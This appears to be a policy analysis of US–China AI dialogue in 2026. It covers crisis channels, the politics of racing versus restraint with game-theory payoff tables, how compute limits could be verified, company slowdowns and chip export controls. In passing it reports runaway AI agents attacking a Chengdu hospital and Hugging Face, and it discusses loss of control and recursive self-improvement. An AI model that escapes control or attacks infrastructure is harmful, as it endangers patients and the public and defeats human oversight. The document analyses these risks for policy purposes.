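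The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what duty staff may send without approval. Addresses, times and whether the agent is still active would be sensible choices. Questions about who ordered an attack, or what Beijing intends to do about it, would still have to go to officials with more authority.

The launch notices could be a useful model for routine messages about AI tests. Washington could tell Beijing when an American company will test hacking agents and which internet addresses the agents will use. If one of those addresses later appeared in a hospital's records, the engineers would know whom to ask. But companies would dislike revealing their schedules, and a spy agency could disguise an operation as an announced test.

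The naval agreement's durability would be harder to copy. Both governments announced the AI channel as a result of a presidential summit, so suspending it would be a conspicuous step in the next dispute. Freeman and McFarland recommend quieter contacts that are less likely to become targets. They also want a non-political coordinator for relations with China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when a new president took office.

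A warning can help even if nobody replies, unlike most of the calls that Beijing ignored. Clinton couldn't explain the Belgrade bombing to Jiang until Jiang agreed to talk. But if Washington sent a written warning listing the addresses used by the Chengdu agent, an official in Beijing could forward them to the hospital even if the two presidents weren't speaking.

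## Why will neither government restrict its own AI development?

A warning from Washington could help the Chengdu hospital survive one runaway agent, but it would not stop the agent's developer from training a more capable one the next month. Neither government has offered to make its developers slow down. Each expects the other to continue and fears the consequences of falling behind. Beijing also suspects that a limit would keep China behind the United States.

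### What the two governments say

Bessent summed up the American position at a public event on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress.

Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. But when Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, as Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He also called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

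Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quoted him saying the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The next day he promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, so he seems to object to foreign rules and anything that slows American companies, but not to every precaution.

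China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). News organisations reported this as a rejection of a slowdown, which it probably was, although the remarks Xinhua published include no explicit refusal. RBC-Ukraine, citing NBC News, reported that the ministry also called AI's development a trend that nobody can stop.

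Chinese leaders nevertheless speak about the dangers more readily than Trump. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, and mentioned the risk of "losing control", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that over the summer Xi called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

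Xi is asking for AI to be kept under control, which does not necessarily require slower development. A government could require every developer to be able to reliably shut down its models and still let it train a new one each month. Control and speed conflict only if methods of control improve more slowly than the models do, which Amodei believes is happening.

### Do their reasons hold up?

Bessent's main fear is that the United States would lose its lead. In May he said Washington could talk to China about AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted the talks would be happening if China were equally far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By that reasoning, China has little incentive to discuss restraint while it is behind.

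Bessent's argument is reasonable against a long pause that only one country observes. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a year-long American pause would probably give China the lead. The argument is weaker against a short delay, since six weeks would shorten a seven-month lead by about a fifth, and it doesn't apply to a limit that both countries keep.

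Both governments also expect AI to make them richer. Trump compared giving up AI development to killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, according to RBC-Ukraine. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing treats AI as a way to raise growth and strengthen China's global power.

A narrow limit would preserve most of those benefits, because factories and offices could keep using existing models. Investors might still object. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported in a headline that shares in chipmakers including Micron and Intel had fallen by up to 7% after the September appeals. But Anthropic's shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). One day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors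 don't always react badly to a delay.

The military argument is harder to answer. Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interpreted this to mean that even America's large defence budget would fail to protect it. Victor Gao, of the Centre for China and Globalisation in Beijing, expressed the same fear from the Chinese side, saying that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported both remarks.

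Bessent's claim seems exaggerated, because both countries' nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Armies also take years to adopt new technology, so a research lead of a few months may not matter much in a war. But an AI that could disable an opponent's air defences would be valuable even if its owner had it for only a week. Neither government can rule out such an AI, and that possibility makes secretly breaking an agreement more tempting.

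Domestic politics explains some of what American officials say about China. Many Americans object to large data centres near their homes, and Trump warned in August that the backlash could give Beijing the upper hand. The Straits Times read Bessent's remarks as aimed at these opponents. Bessent has also told Congress that large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to govern them, because it would stop innovation (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

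This obstacle could shrink, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and Amodei wrote his November proposals for legislation with the new Congress in mind. Trump could still veto a bill. China shows less sign of a domestic argument about how fast to develop AI. Mint reported that senior executives in its AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown.

Each government also has reason to doubt that the other would comply with a limit. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". Beijing can point out that Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in his first month back in office. These doubts justify demanding inspections, but they don't show that a limit with inspections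 would fail.

### Would a limit fix China's second place?

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The Guardian that China is certainly not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms. He said Beijing considers AI a core part of national sovereignty and sees the appeals for a slowdown as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent.

In Amodei's case, the suspicion has some basis. In his September essay, he called for global coordination that would include China, but he also said democracies should keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian governments. He wanted Washington to continue restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. An editorial in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, accused him of trying to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Scholars at Fudan University had already drawn attention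 to a May article by Anthropic that they said urged the United States to slow China's AI development.

The export controls help Amodei persuade Washington to support a slowdown, because they make it less likely that China would catch up while American companies held back. They also give Beijing its best reason to refuse to slow down itself.

A limit on AI development could keep China behind or let it catch up, depending on the form of the limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a test of ability and the best Chinese model scores 90. If both countries stop where they are, the American lead stays at ten points. If they instead agree that nobody may go above 110, American companies reach the ceiling first and have to wait there, while Chinese companies can catch up. Beijing should prefer the ceiling, but Washington would be giving up its lead. A ceiling high enough for Washington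 to accept might do little to reduce the danger.

### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, helps show what a promise could change. Suppose each government can either restrain its AI development or race. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for Washington, and Beijing's are the same with the roles reversed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is to race while the other side holds back:

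| Washington's payoff | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains | 3 | 1 |
| Washington races | 4 | 2 |

If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 2 points by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

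A promise doesn't help here. Even if Washington were certain that Beijing would restrain itself, it would still prefer 4 to 3.

Now suppose that winning the race alone is worse than joint restraint, perhaps because a government that hurries may lose control of what it builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts and don't run off after a hare:

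| Washington's payoff | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains | 4 | 1 |
| Washington races | 3 | 2 |

Washington's best choice now depends on what it expects. If *p* is the probability that Beijing restrains itself, Washington's average payoffs are:

- from restraint: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint and racing are worth the same when *p* is one half. If Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing will hold back, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so it races. At 70%, restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. Talks that raised Washington's estimate from 30% to 70% would change its decision, provided Beijing's expectations moved in the same way.

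Even in a stag hunt, each government has a reason to doubt the other's promises. Washington does better when Beijing holds back, whether Washington holds back too (4 instead of 1) or races (3 instead of 2). A government that secretly planned to race would therefore also promise restraint, hoping the other would hold back. A government could make its promise more believable by acting first, for instance by publicly delaying a model.

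The two countries may also value the outcomes differently. If restraint meant freezing both countries at their current positions, Beijing might rate joint restraint a 2 and both countries racing a 3. It would then refuse a freeze even if it trusted Washington completely.

### Which version do they believe in?

Nobody in either government seems to have described the choice in these terms, so their beliefs have to be inferred. Bessent's remark fits both tables, because in each one a government that is sure its rival will race should race too. The Center for American Progress noticed a similar ambiguity. On an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's mind, which would make this a stag hunt, while on a pessimistic reading it would make no difference.

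Trump's position is easier to identify. He thinks the danger is a hoax, so he sees little benefit in joint restraint, and he has said repeatedly that he wants to stay ahead. He has at least as little reason to hold back as a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic's view is closer to a stag hunt. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic has said that everyone would be better off if companies had a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together. The think tank believes that both countries would lose from an uncontrollable AI, and that they need a shared understanding of the danger more than they need trust.

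Chinese views vary. Li's warning about losing control would fit a stag hunt. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume.

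Which table is correct depends largely on how likely a racing country is to harm itself. Winning alone is attractive if the chance is tiny, but it may be worse than not racing at all if the chance is substantial. Evidence, unlike promises, might settle how large the chance is. Helen Toner, who leads CSET at Georgetown, has argued that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, and she called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control might look like. If a technical briefing convinced Beijing that American fears were justified, it could change how Beijing values the outcomes as well as what it expects Washington to do.

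### How could anyone check a limit?

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections could give governments a reason to keep an agreement, which promises alone can't do. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating government three times out of four, early enough for the other side to start racing again without losing ground. The cheating government gets 2 when caught and 4 when not, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, a government does better by keeping the agreement if inspectors catch cheating more than half the time.

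Large training runs would be the easiest activity to check because they need many chips. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that US rules cover large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (the basic calculations chips perform), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days, while 100 chips hidden in an office would need almost eight years.

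Inspectors would first have to know who owns the chips. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory, but would have trouble finding chips already sold or smuggled. They would also need to know where the data centres are. Satellites can detect large buildings and their power supplies, but 10,000 chips would fit into one part of a large data centre that is also used for permitted work. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, so those countries would have to cooperate.

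The hardest task is finding out what the chips are doing. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later retrieve some of the snapshots and check whether the declared run would have produced them. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would have snapshots it couldn't explain, unless it had used chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

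*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment, so the two governments couldn't install it as soon as they signed an agreement in Miami.

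Inspections also expose secrets. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models or find a weakness to exploit later. Monitoring devices could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a computation followed the rules, but each government would worry that the other had tampered with them.

A limit on computing power may become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and wants the rules eventually to depend on what a model can do. If a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today needed only a tenth as many in a few years, 1,000 chips could train it in a month, and inspectors would have far more buildings to monitor.

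Some proposed limits would be harder still to check. Amodei wants a waiting period before a company may use its newest model to help build the next one. To an outsider, a model writing code for its successor may look much like one writing code for a bank. Someone inside the company would have to see what staff had asked the model to do. Anthropic agreed in September to host independent evaluators, which would help, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept the findings of evaluators it did not help choose.

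On the evidence so far, with several years of preparation the two governments could plausibly verify compliance with a limit on very large training runs in declared data centres. Secret military projects and the everyday use of AI in research would be much harder to check.

### The case for slowing down anyway

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. They urged the US government to support international efforts to pace the automated development of AI, but didn't specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

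The signatories' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds another. Amodei says today's AI can't do this without people but may soon be able to. At that point, a company might have several new generations of a model before it had properly tested the first. A delay would give the company time to catch up on testing.

Amodei's September essay proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and more international cooperation. On 30 November he added five principles for legislation. One, a "speed limit", would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones, and would let regulators extend the wait.

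Anthropic is trying a 14-day version with an exception for safety research, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the website Freedom Bunker's critical summary of the essay. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model do what people intend). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reported that Anthropic had also postponed using one of its advanced models internally and planned to move another 100 employees to safety work. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed some development too, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

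Two leading companies slowed down for a few weeks while rivals continued, and both stayed among the leaders. This is some evidence against the claim that nobody can slow down while rivals continue. It is weak evidence about longer delays, and both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site.

Critics question whether the companies should set the pace of AI development. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the forum in Hong Kong that evidence and market forces should decide it, not powerful figures with vested interests. His worry resembles Bessent's about regulatory capture. A law that only rich laboratories could afford to obey would protect them from smaller competitors. Anthropic's June proposal tried to avoid this by exempting developers that earn less than $500 million from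 AI and spend less than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Advocates of pacing are more likely to reach agreement if they focus on AI self-improvement. Gao Wen, who rejected a general slowdown, said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In September, China's internet regulator published the third version of its AI safety framework, whose new list of risks includes autonomous agents and systems that improve themselves, though the latter are still hypothetical. These concerns overlap considerably with Amodei's, but agreeing to wait 90 days because of a risk is much harder than listing it.

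### Why limits at home have not become mutual limits

Both governments already restrict AI models when they think it is in their interest. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, and the Center for American Progress says it is in effect a secret licensing system. OpenAI agreed under the framework to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model.

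The restrictions on Anthropic were more abrupt. The company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). By mid-July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable but still allowed only approved American users to use Mythos 5.

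China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It said in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, but it had not passed one by early December. Political control is one purpose of Chinese regulation, and China's spy chief listed a political threat among six main AI risks in September, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

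Although Trump's administration has talked of leaving AI alone, it took a leading American model off the market for weeks. China regulates its AI companies more openly than the United States does. Neither fact makes a joint limit much more likely.

Most of the restrictions govern who can use a model or what it may output to the public, so companies can still train more capable ones. The June order made Anthropic lose customers but didn't require it to stop its research, so the order posed little risk to America's lead.

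Each country's restrictions also serve purposes the other doesn't share. Washington wanted to keep Mythos away from foreigners, including Chinese users, so it could hardly offer that restriction to Beijing as a concession. Americans would have no interest in helping to enforce Chinese rules that protect the Communist Party. The American framework also makes a bargain awkward because it exempts Chinese open-weight models, which American technology companies had objected to restricting. So an American developer may need Washington's approval to release a model while a Chinese competitor can offer Americans a similar one without that approval.

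A government can also drop its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. Washington relaxed the controls on Fable within weeks, without needing anyone's permission. Under an agreement with China, it would have had to explain the change or face an accusation of cheating. Vesti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Beijing applies strict rules to AI at home but refuses outside limits on its development.

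Experts disagree about whether the talks should try to combine the two subjects. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the talks. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which the two countries compare methods and each adopts the safeguards it considers useful, whether or not the other does. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of a launch.

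Parallel action requires no inspections or bargaining, but it can produce only the safeguards a country would want even if its rival did nothing. Washington has good reason to keep a model capable of hacking away from criminals whatever Beijing does, but it is much less likely to hold back its next model for a year if Beijing might not do the same.

Beijing may be willing to go a little further. In its post before the September talks, CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The post did not commit Beijing to anything. A model that can design a dangerous virus would be an obvious candidate for such tests, but one that finds flaws in software would be harder to classify because hospitals, spies and software companies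 all want that capability.

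## What should the talks cover, and could they do harm?

At the next session of the AI dialogue, officials could use the Chengdu attack to compare how their countries test AI agents, or agree that hospitals are off limits. They could also spend the day arguing about chips, as they did in Geneva. Experts in both countries have published rival plans for the talks, and some American politicians doubt the talks should happen at all.

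### What American experts propose

MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to share technical practices without bargaining. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers: hacking, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cripple infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models before release and keeps them inside safe environments. The other could copy whatever seemed useful, in line with Sheehan's idea of parallel action.

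An engineer who isn't negotiating can admit that a test works badly without asking for anything in return. But a regular seminar on testing wouldn't establish whom Beijing should call during an attack. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

Triolo would put emergencies first. He wants a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and AI use by non-state actors. If the two governments had already declared hospitals off limits, Beijing wouldn't have to persuade Washington that the Chengdu attack was serious. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the next phase. Espionage is an obvious difficulty, since neither government would agree to a red line that its own hackers regularly cross. A red line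 on attacking hospitals would be easier to agree on than one on hacking in general.

McGuire wants safety agreements that constrain both countries' AI. He would tighten export controls and keep them out of the talks, and he argues that doing so would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Unlike an exchange of methods, an agreement would give Washington commitments to hold Beijing to. But Beijing has no obvious reason to accept limits on its models while it is losing access to chips.

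The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to discuss slowing down. Before the September meetings it proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings
- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development
- a working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace AI, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI is a public good, which both countries would publish
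- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The September texts cover the first item through the incident channel and give a rough date for more talks, but they leave out the rest. According to Geopolitechs, Trump had already told Fox News in May that agreeing on guardrails while competing was "a little hard."

Publishing safety research is the most original of the five ideas. The think tank argues that it could help the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the methods into their open-weight models. It also says that such methods give nobody a long-term competitive advantage. That is doubtful, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. Companies would probably share ways to detect an escaping agent more readily than ways to train an obedient one.

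MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after the two sides had gradually built some trust. The Center for American Progress thinks a shared understanding of the danger is enough to start discussing them. Which is better depends on how fast the danger is growing. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face become much more capable within a year, a gradual start could leave both governments unprepared. If the agents improve more slowly, an early demand to slow down could end the talks before they produce anything. The incident channel would be useful in either case, so it makes sense to finish it first.

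### What Chinese officials and scholars propose

Just before the September summit, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on its front page for AI to become "a new frontier for China-US cooperation", according to Mint's *Trump and Xi may not resolve their AI rivalry*. But Beijing has been vague about what the cooperation should include. Xiao complained in early September that Beijing had published no clear agenda, which left Washington to propose most of the topics. The closest thing to an official position was the CCTV post from around the same time, which set two conditions.

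The first was to distinguish a genuine security threat from "what is merely technological competition". A written definition would make it harder for Washington to cite security whenever it wanted to hold back a Chinese company, and harder for Beijing to dismiss every safety request as protectionism. But the two governments might agree on a term and still mean different things by it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that "loss of control" has many definitions in China, according to the Center for American Progress.

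CCTV also wanted the United States to prove that its rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict model releases. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. That seems generous, since state governments took those steps and the federal framework for frontier models remains secret. The passage that the think tank quotes also contains no offer of audits of Chinese companies. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes that both countries exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, which would be fairer.

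Xiao's plan is more concrete than CCTV's. To reduce misuse, she suggests that the governments list protected kinds of infrastructure and unacceptable uses of AI in hacking. Hospitals would be an obvious entry. To deal with malfunctions, a joint technical group would compare tests and ways of classifying risks. She thinks AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subject, and so the easiest place to show goodwill. But officials who need something to announce could fill a session with child safety and postpone discussing runaway agents.

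Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, wants to extend the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons to Russia, Britain and France, and to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Trump, Xi and Putin could have extended it in Shenzhen, but their declaration on nuclear war apparently left AI out.

Cai wants the talks to focus on serious dangers and warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a say. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead. Both views may be right at different stages. The two countries may be better placed to start alone, since two contact offices are easier to link than fifty, but other countries may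 need to be included later because an agent that can attack a hospital in Chengdu can also attack one in Jakarta.

Xiao's plan resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's closely enough that negotiators could combine them. She adds a request that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session.

### Should chips be on the agenda?

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its chip export controls, which Xiao had asked it not to do. Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, but some have rented them in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Roughly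 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take them more than a year. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power at a foreign site to run existing models, but not to train the largest new ones quickly.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the text of the rule says it will undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". Beijing could describe this as technological competition under CCTV's standard. Washington would presumably reply that the most advanced models are a security threat. In effect, the United States has imposed a limit on computing power on Chinese companies abroad that it won't accept at home.

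China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked Washington to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

All the American experts who have taken a position on chips want them kept out of the AI talks. In China, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in those talks. Beijing can indeed verify chip supplies more easily than intentions. But if chips were on the agenda, warnings about runaway agents might come to depend on a chip deal, since Beijing could withhold warnings, or Washington chips, to get better terms.

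If the talks exclude chips, Beijing can still bargain over them elsewhere. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began to judge each case separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Fudan University cites a Reuters report from May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, partly because Beijing disliked the conditions, which included testing in the United States and a payment to the US government. So even if the United States offered chips in safety talks, it might not get much in return.

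Xiao's quiet period before each session would restrict US policy little if it were short. A week's delay would have moved the November rule to after the summit. A month would be more restrictive, because the two presidents planned four meetings in 2026 and Washington would have had to avoid new controls for about a third of the year. Trump seems unlikely to agree in any case. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings.

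### Copied models, open models and closed models

Washington accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of "industrial scale" distillation, and China's government says the accusations are unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). To settle the dispute, the two governments would have to agree which uses of a model's outputs are improper and how to gather evidence. American companies might have to reveal how they detected the copying, which would help others avoid detection. The Center for American Progress fears that this dispute and the one about chips could leave no time to discuss safety. Trade negotiators could handle both disputes instead.

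Whether a copied model keeps the original's safeguards is one question about distillation that does belong in the AI dialogue. Engineers could test a model's safeguards without deciding whether its developer had copied anything.

Open-weight models are harder to leave out, because they undermine Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander would still not press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its whole AI industry. The request would also contradict American policy, since the Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its 2025 AI Action Plan. They suggest that the two countries work together to make open models more secure, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

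That research would come too late if somebody published a dangerous model next spring. The governments could go a little further, without bargaining, by telling each other which tests a model should pass before publication. Beijing may be more willing to restrict open models than Americans assume. In a July speech, Xi praised openness but also asked for AI to be "secure and controllable". Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict its own open models if they caused security problems, according to the Center for American Progress.

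Chinese access to closed American models has few supporters in Washington. A Chinese hacking unit could use such access as easily as a hospital could. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use its Mythos model to strengthen their defences, but none of the original members was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive", and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep it off the agenda.

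Some Chinese organisations may not want American models anyway. Xiao reports that Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database claimed to have found a backdoor in it.

Software fixes are easier to share than AI models. When a Glasswing member finds a flaw in widely used software and the developer fixes it, Chinese users can usually install the fix too. Meanwhile, the US government can decide on access to each model separately. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule removed a general Biden-era control on exporting model parameters. But the government had shown in June that it could still restrict Mythos by order.

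### Who should attend?

CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent and He Lifeng discussed trade and AI together in September. Bessent has this role partly because David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, left that post vacant in March. Fudan University notes that the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the May summit.

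The November chip rule has complicated Bessent's position. The Commerce Department published the rule, but its announcement says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed about the rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* says Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through.

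Bessent, who wants Beijing to trust American warnings, is therefore also helping to cut off Chinese companies' computing power. One advantage is that he evidently has enough influence to keep a promise. But he could also trade chips for safety commitments, and Chinese negotiators will probably expect him to, even though Greer has said export controls are not part of the talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. In July they mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders. Triolo responded that political authority helps only if both sides also bring people who understand hacking, intelligence and the work of AI laboratories.

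Neither government appears to have named such people by early December. Bessent and He could approve an agenda and then leave the work to a standing group. CAISI and American cyber-defence staff could meet experts from China's internet regulator and industry ministry, both of which took part in the Geneva talks. The Center for American Progress would add companies and independent safety groups where appropriate. Company engineers know their own models best, but they would also learn about a competitor's weaknesses, so it may be better to invite them only when the group discusses an incident involving their company.

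Defence officials need to attend any session on human involvement in military decisions, because Treasury staff can't explain under what conditions a ship's missile system fires by itself.

### Could talking do harm?

American doubts about the talks don't follow party lines. Semafor reports that Republican senator James Lankford supports them, while Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, is open to the idea but wants details. Blumenthal, also a Democrat, is wary.

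His worry about stolen intellectual property is plausible, but no public evidence seems to show that an AI dialogue has led to any theft. The Geneva meeting was probably too unproductive to reveal much. The risk would grow if the talks improved, because detailed instructions for testing whether a model can break into a bank also explain how to make it try. Delegates could describe which abilities they test and how they score the results, but withhold the attack methods. Their security agencies could approve a written list of permitted subjects before each session.

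Talks could also make people think the danger is under control. Some announcements encourage that belief, such as Trump's "joint guardrails" and Bessent's account of a military understanding that Beijing hasn't confirmed. But neither government has visibly relaxed, and Washington tightened its chip controls less than two months after agreeing to the dialogue. The governments could reduce the risk by publishing identical texts and saying when officials last met and whether the incident channel has passed its tests.

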